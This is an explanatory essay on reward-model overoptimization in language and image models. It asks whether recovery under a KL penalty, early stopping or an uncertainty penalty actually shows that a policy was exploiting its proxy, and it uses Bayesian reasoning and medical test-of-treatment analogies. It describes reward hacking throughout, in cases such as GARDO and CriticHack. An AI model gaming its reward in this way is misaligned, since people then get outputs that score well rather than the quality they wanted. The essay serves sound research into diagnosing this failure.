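# Does success with a KL penalty, early stopping or an uncertainty penalty show that a model was exploiting its proxy?

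## What do the three methods do, and what would make a failure exploitation?

In machine learning, overoptimization occurs when a model trained to raise a score keeps raising it while the quality the score is meant to measure gets worse. It arises because nobody can write a formula for a good answer or a good picture, so developers of language models and image generators train a second model to predict, for instance, which of two outputs a person would prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well. The learned score is the *proxy*, and the quality it stands in for is the *true reward*. The model that produces the outputs is called the *policy*, as is usual in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on what it tries. The *reference policy* is that model before this round of training.

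Engineers who run into the pattern commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference, stop training sooner, or lower scores that look unreliable. Quality often recovers, but that alone doesn't show that the policy was exploiting faults in the proxy, because these remedies also tend to keep the policy closer to where it began. A policy that has changed less will usually have suffered less damage, whatever the cause.

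### A case from image generation

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to put legible text in images. Their proxy was text accuracy, measured by a program that reads text in images. They checked overall quality with several measures, including HPSv3, a learned predictor of human preference that was not used in training. Before fine-tuning, the generator scored 0.58 on text accuracy and 9.70 on HPSv3. After 600 steps without a penalty, text accuracy had risen to 0.92 and HPSv3 had fallen to 8.32. A second run, identical except for a small penalty on distance from the reference, ended at 0.86 on text accuracy and 9.89 on HPSv3.

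He and colleagues call the first outcome reward hacking, and it is easy to see why. The reading program attends to letters and ignores the rest of the picture, and the unpenalized training produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Yet the penalized run also gained less on the proxy, 0.28 against 0.34. Perhaps the penalty kept the generator away from pictures that the program overrates. Perhaps the last stretch of training does harm for some other reason and the penalty merely prevented the generator from getting that far. The two runs fit either story. (HPSv3 is itself a learned score, so even the loss of quality rests on a second proxy.)

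### How the methods work

The usual measure of distance from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a picture is either legible or illegible, and the reference produces a legible one 20% of the time. A policy that produces a legible one half the time has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. The divergence is 0.83 nats at 80% legible and 1.61 at 100%. It is infinite if the policy produces something that the reference never produces.

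A KL penalty subtracts this distance, times a coefficient $\beta$, from the average proxy score $r$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. It takes the reference probability of each output, multiplies it by an exponential of the score, and rescales so that the total is one:

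$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

To check this, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the two limits. The policy stays near the reference when $\beta$ is very large, and concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference can produce as $\beta$ approaches zero.

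For a pass/fail score, the optimum raises the log-odds of passing by exactly $1/\beta$ on every prompt, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) sets out. From a starting pass rate of 20%, or odds of one to four, the optimum passes 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows what the penalty rewards and discourages.

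Neither the true reward nor the proxy's error appears in the objective, so a rare output incurs the same deduction whether the proxy scored it rightly or wrongly. The penalty therefore protects against the proxy's errors only to the extent that they lie away from the reference. Zhao gives this protection as one of the penalty's purposes, since the penalty keeps the policy near the region on which developers trained the reward model. Sometimes a penalty only delays collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports this for a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, tuned to raise measures of its own certainty.

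Early stopping does not change the objective. If $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ steps, the engineer keeps $\pi_\tau$ for some $\tau$ before the proxy score levels off. The engineer may stop when a separate measure of quality peaks, if such a measure exists, or at a fixed limit on steps or KL divergence. In machine learning, "early stopping" also has an older meaning, which is to stop training a predictor before it overfits. Here it means stopping the policy's training, while the proxy stays fixed.

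An uncertainty penalty changes the score itself:

$$r_\lambda(x) = r(x) - \lambda\, u(x),$$

where $u(x)$ estimates how unreliable the proxy is on output $x$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction. The common estimate is disagreement. An engineer trains several proxies and takes the standard deviation of their scores. If three of them all give 0.9, the deduction is zero. If they give 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4, the average is still 0.9, but the standard deviation is 0.41 and with $\lambda = 1$ the score drops to 0.49. An engineer can combine this with a KL penalty by putting $r_\lambda$ in place of $r$ in the formula for the optimum. He and colleagues use disagreement differently. They deduct nothing from the score and instead apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples on which the proxy is most out of line with two other reward models.

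### Four explanations of a decline

A successful remedy seems to confirm that the model was exploiting its proxy. *Exploitation* means that the optimizer arrives at certain outputs because the proxy overrates them, so the proxy's error (proxy minus true reward) is larger on those outputs than on comparable outputs produced some other way. Exploitation doesn't require intention, so a training procedure that mechanically reinforces whatever scores well can exploit a proxy.

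A proxy can also be wrong simply because an input is unlike its training data. This is *coverage error*, an ordinary failure of learned predictors. For example, a reward model trained on short answers may misjudge long ones, no matter who wrote them or why.

The *selection effect* can occur even when all the inputs are familiar. The highest of many noisy scores is the highest partly by luck, so the true value is on average lower than the score.

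Last, *optimizer failure* is a decline that the training procedure would cause even with an exact proxy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called the wider problem the "reward-result gap". Even with a correct reward, an agent may behave badly because it explores too little, because the reward is too sparse, or because poor settings stall the training. They listed this gap separately from reward hacking and from reward models facing inputs outside their training distribution, so the distinction is older than most of the experiments.

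For the image generator, He and colleagues' standard algorithm divides each group of scores by its standard deviation, which magnifies meaningless differences when the scores are nearly equal. When they removed this division, the unpenalized run ended with almost the same text accuracy (0.92 instead of 0.93) and a somewhat better HPSv3 score (8.32 instead of 8.11). This suggests that the procedure contributed slightly to the failure, but the division was presumably amplifying noise in the proxy, so the case is mixed.

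Loss of variety is harder to classify. In *AR-GRPO* (2025), an image generator trained without a KL penalty did better on measures of single-image quality, but its recall, which reflects how much of the range of real images it covers, was only 0.32. The formula for the optimum predicts some narrowing as $\beta$ shrinks, even if the proxy scores each image perfectly. Whether the loss is a fault of the optimizer or the proxy depends on whether the true reward included variety.

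### Why noise alone opens a gap but causes no fall

The selection effect has exact mathematics in a simple case. Let the proxy equal the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$ with mean zero, both normally distributed. Among outputs whose proxy score is $s$, the expected true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{proxy}=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[X]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

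If truth and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An output that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be 1.5 points better than average. If the score rises to 4 points above average, the expected truth rises to 2. The expected gap between proxy and truth widens from 1.5 to 2, but the output is still expected to improve. Noisier scores make the fraction smaller but never negative.

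In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the true reward rose and then fell. They concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or something besides noise was at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show why the assumptions matter in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur, determines whether further optimization becomes merely useless or harmful. When huge errors are common enough, the highest scores mostly reflect large errors, and performance on the true goal can fall after an initial rise.

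Even so, if the error is independent of true quality, a rule that favors high scores cannot bring average true quality below the reference's, because better outputs are always more likely to score high. The image generator's HPSv3 score ended below its starting value. If HPSv3 is a fair measure of quality, independent noise alone cannot explain that drop.

### Goodhart's law

These distinctions overlap with an older classification in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which separates four ways that optimizing a measure can destroy its relation to the goal. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

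The *regressional* kind is the selection effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. In the *extremal* kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relation no longer holds, as when winds exceed a gauge's design limits and its readings become systematically too low. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation, so extremal effects are close to coverage error. *Causal* effects arise when someone acts on a correlate that does not produce the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades does not teach them anything. *Adversarial* effects require a second agent with its own aims, as in the perhaps apocryphal story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

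Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to account for most of the decline in their experiments. They expected no adversarial effects, because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. They did not test either interpretation separately. All four kinds in the classification concern the relation between a measure and a goal, so it does not cover optimizer failure, which can occur even when the two are identical. Exploitation in the sense used here does not require the adversarial kind, because ordinary training can favor an extremal error without any agent that has aims of its own.

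### Origin and pursuit are separate questions

Much writing on the subject conflates where the proxy's error came from with whether the optimizer reached the output because of that error. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. That error arose in the reward model's training. If a policy trained on this model apologizes more and more, we need to know that the inflated score caused the increase, and not, say, a shift toward harder requests, before we can call it exploitation.

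A policy can exploit a coverage error, so evidence that an error lies outside the reward model's training data does not count against exploitation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that was trained only on cases in which longer answers were better and so extrapolates the trend without limit. If training then lengthens the answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher, the policy is exploiting a coverage error. If the same reward model instead scores long answers from a new group of human writers, the coverage error is still there, but nobody has exploited it.

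The common measurements do not separate the questions either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the proxy and a held-out reference score as a measure of how much the policy exploits the reward model's idiosyncrasies. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap similarly at one point. But under their own formula for noisy scores, selecting high scores always produces a gap, so its size alone cannot measure exploitation in the narrower sense. Under the formal definition that He and colleagues adopt, a proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference. This clearly describes a bad outcome, but that outcome could have several different causes.

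### The view that it is all distribution shift

Some researchers would see no point in asking what makes a failure exploitation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a type of distribution shift. Developers fit the reward model to outputs of the reference policy, but the policy then changes, and the fitted parameters are no longer right for its new outputs. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model with weights that correct for this change. Zhao likewise writes that reward hacking can be viewed as distribution shift.

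The formula for the optimum strengthens this view because it specifies the shift exactly. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes judging the optimized policy as a prediction problem under the reference distribution with exponential weights. For example, a proxy might be right about everything except one type of worthless output, which it scores at 1 while scoring everything else at 0. If the reference produces that type once in a thousand times, the proxy's average error under the reference is 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy produces the worthless type about 96% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it does so less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is the same whether we say that the policy exploited a flaw or that the distribution shifted toward a region where the proxy was bad.

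But "distribution shift" also covers changes in users, changes in prompts, and policy drift from training noise. Those shifts aren't tied to the proxy's mistakes, which may go in either direction. Optimizing against a proxy moves the policy toward high scores, so it tends to find outputs that the proxy overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that optimization concentrates on regions where the proxy's error is large. It compares this to selective inference, the problem of drawing conclusions from data after picking out whatever looked best. The distribution-shift view correctly describes how the proxy comes to be wrong, but it leaves open how much of the error arises because the proxy steered the policy, which one can try to measure.

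### Compared with what?

Exploitation, as defined above, means an error larger than on comparable outputs, and there are two natural ways to make outputs comparable.

One way to check for exploitation is to compare the true quality of outputs from the optimized policy and the reference that have the same proxy score, say 3. If the optimized policy's outputs are worse, the optimizer has found something that sampling from the reference would not have found by luck at that score. The other way is to compare the optimized policy with one that has moved equally far from the reference in KL divergence without guidance from the proxy, for instance by training on the true reward, and see which policy's outputs the proxy overrates more.

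The verdicts can conflict, as they do for the one-in-a-thousand fault. Matching on score shows no exploitation, because every output scoring 1 is worthless in the reference too, so the error is identical. The exponential factor depends only on the score, so outputs with equal scores always keep their relative frequency. The exact optimum can therefore never look worse than the reference at a given score. Matching on distance shows an excess nearly as large as it could be. The policy with $\beta = 0.1$ is about 6.4 nats from the reference, and the proxy overrates its outputs by 0.96 on average, while a policy equally far away that produced only correctly scored outputs would show no error. Most people would call this case exploitation, which suggests that matching on score tests for something narrower than they have in mind.

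A robot experiment shows the same tension. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a learned reward model called Robometer. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, and failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. True success went up, so this is not overoptimization in the strict sense. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of task completion gained 13.9 points of success and only 1.6 points of wrong-drawer failures, and the effect of Robometer persisted when the comparison was between policies equally far from the starting policy. That baseline attributes the extra wrong-drawer failures to the learned reward. But on the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only about 54% of the time, barely above chance. High-scoring attempts therefore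 already included many wrong drawers, and comparing the trained policy with untrained attempts that had similar scores would remove much of the excess.

Each baseline also has a practical weakness. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place, because a policy can move far in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* sampling (drawing *n* outputs from the reference and keeping the top scorer), while the two looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Matching on score avoids that problem, but reference outputs that score high enough to compare soon become too rare to find. Best-of-*n* reaches a KL divergence of about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so even 60,000 samples per prompt reach only about 10 nats, and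 each further nat multiplies the number of samples by almost three.

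## When does a successful treatment reveal the cause of a failure?

If quality recovers after an engineer adds a KL penalty, that could be decent evidence that the policy was exploiting its proxy, but it does not prove it. Keeping the policy near the reference should help if the policy was exploiting its proxy, but it might also help if something else was wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the penalty would help when exploitation is not the cause.

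### What doctors infer from a cure

Doctors use the term diagnosis *ex juvantibus* (Latin for "from that which helps") for inferring the cause of an illness from a treatment that works. The inference can be wrong, since aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

*Diagnosis using "test of treatment"* (Glasziou, Rose and colleagues, 2009) describes when it is reasonable to use a patient's response to treatment as a diagnostic test. One diagnosis should already be highly probable, the treatment should work for most patients who have that condition, and there should be a short-term result to measure. Doctors have used edrophonium in this way to test for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, even though the drug acts too briefly to be a long-term treatment.

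What a successful treatment reveals also depends on how often people without the condition get better. Glasziou and colleagues cite five randomized trials that used acid-suppressing drugs to test for reflux disease and checked the results against 24-hour acidity monitoring. On average, 78% of patients with reflux responded, but so did 46% of patients without it. If a doctor initially thought a patient had a 50% chance of having reflux, a response should raise that estimate to only about 63%.

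Doctors have also changed their minds about particular tests. Glasziou and colleagues listed nitroglycerin for atypical chest pain as a useful test of treatment. Guideline Central's *Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* now advises against using relief with nitroglycerin to diagnose heart pain. The drug also relaxes the esophagus, so it can relieve pain that does not come from the heart.

Clinics in poorer countries often give patients with a long-lasting cough an ordinary antibiotic that hardly affects tuberculosis bacteria. If the patient improves, clinicians rule out tuberculosis. Divala, Corbett and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis in symptomatic adults in Malawi (ACT-TB study)*, randomly assigned 1,583 adults to one of two antibiotics or to neither. Among patients on azithromycin, 89% of those whose tests showed no tuberculosis felt better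 by day 8, as did 89% (25 of 28) of those who had it. With amoxicillin the figures were 89% and 77%, so improvement was slight evidence against tuberculosis, though the tuberculosis groups were small.

The antibiotics did work. Among tuberculosis-free patients, 79% improved without either drug, about ten percentage points fewer than among those given antibiotics. A treatment can therefore have a real effect and still be nearly useless for diagnosis.

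### Evidence counts by its likelihood ratio

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis $H$ and an observation $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not } H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For the reflux test it is 0.78/0.46, or about 1.7. Improvement on azithromycin, as evidence against tuberculosis, has a ratio of almost exactly 1. For comparison, *Diagnostic accuracy of signs and symptoms in acute coronary syndrome* estimates that pain spreading to both arms has a ratio of about 2.7 for a heart attack.

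This example applies the rule to a policy whose true reward has declined. It leaves out the selection effect, which in its simple form does not lower true reward, and compares exploitation, coverage error and optimizer failure. The table gives an invented prior probability for each cause and two invented sets of probabilities that a KL penalty would help.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of improvement, broad remedy | Posterior | Chance of improvement, specific remedy | Posterior |
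|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coverage error | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Optimizer failure | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With the broad remedy, the total probability of improvement is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.83, and exploitation accounts for 0.45 of that, or 54%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the engineer, who began at 50%, has learned almost nothing. With the specific remedy, the ratio is about 6 and the probability of exploitation rises to 86%, even though this remedy is less likely than the broad one to work against exploitation (0.80 instead of 0.90). The increase comes entirely from the specific remedy's low chance of working in the other two rows.

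A KL penalty looks much more like the broad remedy, partly because of how engineers choose its coefficient. A strong enough penalty holds the policy at the reference. If training has pushed true reward below its starting value, some coefficient will raise it again under any of the three explanations, just by undoing the training. An engineer who tries several coefficients and reports the best one is therefore almost certain to find an improvement. A recovery to well above the starting value is less trivial, but it can still happen whenever early training helps and later training does harm.

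Researchers also disagree about the cause of failures that respond to the same remedies. When language models lose variety during training and produce the same few kinds of answer, engineers commonly respond with a strong KL penalty or early stopping. Several earlier papers blamed a faulty reward, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself causes the narrowing. If that is right even some of the time, the chance that these remedies help a model that was not exploiting its proxy cannot be very low.

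### Three worlds with the same cure

A toy model takes this to the limit. Let $d$ be how far training has carried the policy from the reference, in arbitrary units, and let the true reward be

$$R(d) = d - 0.1d^2.$$

It rises to 2.5 at $d = 5$ and then falls to 0.9 at $d = 9$. Training ends at $d = 9$ without a penalty and at $d = 5$ with one.

Suppose this curve appears in three different worlds. In the exploitation world, the optimizer finds outputs that the proxy overrates, while the proxy is right about other outputs equally far from the reference. In the coverage world, the proxy overrates everything at that distance, including outputs the optimizer did not choose. In the optimizer-failure world, the proxy is exact, but badly tuned updates move the policy past the best point.

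The penalty raises true reward from 0.9 to 2.5 in all three worlds, so neither the improvement nor its size is evidence about whether the model was exploiting its proxy. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the probability of exploitation stays at 0.5.

The proxy's curve is more useful. In the exploitation and coverage worlds the proxy equals $d$, so it keeps climbing between $d = 5$ and $d = 9$ while true reward falls. In the optimizer-failure world the proxy equals the true reward, and both fall from 2.5 to 0.9. An engineer who sees the proxy still climbing in the unpenalized run can rule out optimizer failure, which raises the probability of exploitation to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. That is a larger increase than the broad remedy produced in the table, and checking the curve requires no second training run. The curve can't distinguish exploitation from coverage error, so the engineer would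 still need control outputs that are at the same distance but that the optimizer did not select.

A rising proxy score rules out optimizer failure only if the damage from that failure would have shown up in the score. In He and colleagues' image generator, the text-reading program's scores could keep rising while an unstable optimization procedure ruined the backgrounds. The rising score shows that the proxy missed the damage, but not whether the proxy's errors led the optimizer to cause it.

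### When a cure does carry information

A successful treatment is much better evidence of what caused a failure when it acts on only one possible cause. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In the first version, a limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) cut off every answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, about 3% of answers ran over, and the average reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of roughly 3. A longer limit doesn't correct a bad reward, so its success is strong evidence that the short limit was the problem. Verma could also count the truncated answers directly, so the diagnosis didn't depend only on the treatment's success.

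A broad treatment can be informative too, if someone predicted the size of the response beforehand. Suppose the recovery has a 60% chance of falling within a certain narrow range if the exploitation account is right, but only a 10% chance under each of the other two accounts, which allow many sizes of recovery. If the recovery falls in that range, the probability of exploitation rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.03 + 0.02), or about 0.86, as large an increase as the specific remedy produced.

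The formula for the optimal policy can provide such predictions. For the one-in-a-thousand fault, it predicts that raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 will reduce the worthless type from nearly all outputs to almost none. If an engineer had identified the fault, written down the exact shares and then observed them, it would be hard to explain the match by an unstable training procedure. The prediction has to be made before the treatment is tried, because almost any recovery can be made to fit exploitation afterwards. It also has to differ from what the rival explanations predict, which is why it would be no use in the toy model.

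Glasziou and colleagues recommend withdrawing the treatment and then reintroducing it as another safeguard. They describe a patient with asthma who suspected that the drug theophylline was making it worse. A trial with three periods on the drug and three on a placebo confirmed the suspicion. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is to repeat the training, with and without the remedy, from several random starting points.

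*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) shows why it is important to repeat a successful run. The paper studies reasoning models that receive a bonus for keeping correct answers short. Some runs also penalized long incorrect answers, and every setting with that penalty collapsed, with very short reasoning and a sustained loss of accuracy. The paper concludes that this "confirms" that the instability comes strictly from the presence of a length gradient, meaning a training pressure on length. But a second run without the penalty, from a different initialization, also collapsed. The bonus for short correct answers may have been enough to cause the collapse on its own, or the cause may have been something else. Either way, removing the penalty on incorrect answers did not reliably prevent collapse, and a single successful run would not have shown this.

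Repeating an experiment shows that a remedy works, but not why. In the toy model, ten runs with the penalty would all recover in each of the three worlds.

### From a failed remedy to a cause

Engineers also draw conclusions from remedies that fail. When success was likely under every explanation, failure is more surprising and can shift the probabilities further than success would. If the broad remedy in the table had failed, the probability of exploitation would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.29, and coverage error and optimizer failure would each have been at 0.35. The engineer would have had a reason to doubt exploitation but no way to choose between the other two.

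Clinicians who treat a failed course of antibiotics as a sign of tuberculosis face the same difficulty. In Divala and colleagues' trial, 48 patients with test results had not improved on amoxicillin, and only 7 of them (about 15%) had tuberculosis. That was roughly twice the rate in the whole amoxicillin group, but most of the patients who had not improved were ill with something else.

Verma draws this kind of conclusion about a language model that answered questions with the help of a search tool. The reward was a written formula rather than a learned score, and it added a measure of correctness to several smaller terms for good habits, such as basing answers on the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. The model could earn credit for those habits even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct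 answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed as answers grew too long and hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, and the book presents this as proof that the structure of the reward was the root cause.

The failure of the doubled length limit to fix the problem is evidence against the limit as the cause, but it doesn't help to choose between the other candidates. Suppose that before the test the length limit had a probability of 0.4, the reward structure 0.3 and some instability in training 0.3. Suppose too that doubling the limit had a 10% chance of failing if the limit was to blame, and a 90% chance otherwise. After the failure, the probability of the length limit falls to about 0.07, and the other two rise to about 0.47 each, so they remain equally probable. The result can only single out the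 reward structure if nothing else was a serious candidate. The limit could also still be the cause, because doubling it may not have been enough. Glasziou and colleagues list an insufficient dose among the reasons why a correct treatment can appear to fail.

The earlier decline is better evidence for Verma's diagnosis. The training score held up while accuracy fell, as one would expect if the model was earning credit for good habits instead of correct answers. A short length limit would not obviously produce that pattern. Verma's later experiments make the collapse itself harder to explain. If credit for good habits had caused it, removing that credit should have prevented it, but a run that rewarded only correctness also collapsed, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. A run that kept the original kind of summed reward did not collapse, though its results were worse than those of a version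 that rewarded good habits only to the extent that the answer was correct.

Verma concludes from these runs that tying the extra credit to correctness does more to improve the quality of training than to keep it from collapsing. The surviving run apparently also used Clip-Cov, a change to the training updates meant to keep the model exploring, since Verma tested removing Clip-Cov separately. Clip-Cov may be why the run survived. If so, the reward structure would explain the fall in accuracy, but the collapse would be due at least partly to unstable training, and doubling the length limit could not have revealed that.

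## Does a KL penalty do more than stop the optimizer early?

In the toy model with three worlds, the KL penalty only ended training at an earlier point on the same curve. A real penalty acts throughout training, so it might also lead the policy to better outputs, as well as limit how far it moves from the reference. If so, a penalized policy would have a higher true reward than an unpenalized policy that had moved equally far.

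Gao and colleagues (2022) found that a KL penalty gave no benefit beyond that of early stopping. They compared runs by their *reward frontier*, the curve of true reward reached at each KL divergence from the reference model. Early stopping ends an unpenalized run at a point on its frontier. If a penalty only leads to a point on the same frontier, an engineer who finds that both remedies restore quality has only one piece of evidence.

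### A gold model in place of human judges

Human ratings cost too much for the many measurements that such a curve needs, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The model came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on training language models to follow instructions. The researchers used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons. They held out a tenth for validation and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

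The gold model supplied the labels, so its score is the true reward by construction, and the researchers could compute it for any output. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, and the setup leaves out this source of error.

The gold score rose and then fell, and simple formulas fit the curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the reference's score set to zero, they are

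$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the data and differ between the two methods. Setting the slope to zero shows where each curve turns. Best-of-*n* sampling peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at the reference's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. (The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite.)

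Larger proxies delayed the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while $\beta$ shrank. If $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak in true reward from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better score and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

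The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats, and then tested it at 60,000. It correctly predicted the shape of the decline, but the formula would be the same whatever produced that shape.

### Varying the penalty

None of those runs used a KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues trained several policies that differed only in the penalty's coefficient, using 1.2 billion parameters for each policy and for the proxy. They tracked each run's KL divergence from the reference, proxy score and gold score.

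A penalized run levels off sooner, so the runs look different when plotted against training steps. When the researchers plotted gold score against KL divergence instead, the curves coincided. Suppose an unpenalized run passes 20 nats on its way to 100, while a penalized run settles at 20. The two policies would then have the same gold score at 20 nats, as far as the researchers could measure. The penalty limited how far the policy moved but had no visible effect on its gold score at a given KL divergence, so the paper describes the penalty's effect as akin to early stopping.

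At a given KL divergence, however, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalized ones, so the gap between proxy and true scores was *larger* with the penalty. The formula for the optimal policy explains the higher proxy scores. The penalized optimum has the highest average proxy score of any policy at its KL divergence, because a policy with the same divergence and a higher score would also do better on the penalized objective. Without the penalty, nothing discourages changes that increase the divergence without raising the proxy score, and an unpenalized run makes some of them.

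The formula does not explain why none of the extra proxy score was true reward. If the proxy's only fault had been simple independent noise, we would expect part of the extra score to be real. The result is also another reason not to measure exploitation by the gap between proxy score and true reward. Measured that way at a fixed distance, exploitation would be worse with the penalty, even in a run where the penalty raised the final true reward.

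Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. They mostly used the default settings of their algorithm, PPO, and ran the sweep with only one policy size and one proxy size. PPO itself also discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version. This indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence from the reference. It appeared to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the researchers say they do not know why.

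### Later evidence for and against

Following this result, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) set the KL penalty to zero in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* when they trained policies with PPO against ten reward models. They had made these models by flipping different shares of the training labels. Reward models with similar accuracy on a fixed test led to policies of quite different quality. The researchers also point out that one cannot tell from an optimized policy's performance whether a problem came from optimizing the policy or from learning the reward.

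The same rise and fall also occurs with newer kinds of proxy. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy learned from scores based on written grading criteria. On a set of medical questions unlike its training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. This result does not repeat the comparison of penalties, however.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the statistical survey of the same name) disagrees, stating that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. If that were generally true, the frontiers in the 2022 sweep should have differed between penalty strengths.

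Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give evidence that the gold score depends on more than KL divergence from the original model. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, again with a gold reward model as the judge. One method, called reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but periodically makes the current policy the new reference. When they plotted gold score against KL divergence from the original model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with resets reached scores that the ordinary penalty did not match at any coefficient they tried. The gold model scored its summaries above human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary penalty. On the best of their four models, though, resets made little difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

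If training reached the exact optimum, resets could not help in this way. The first round would multiply the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and each later round would multiply the result by the same factor, so $i$ rounds would produce the same policy as one round with the weaker coefficient $\beta/i$. Ackermann and colleagues derive this and then show that weakening the penalty does not reproduce the benefit, so the benefit must come from the path training takes. They think that long training between resets settles the policy in flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. They also found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs as training settled.

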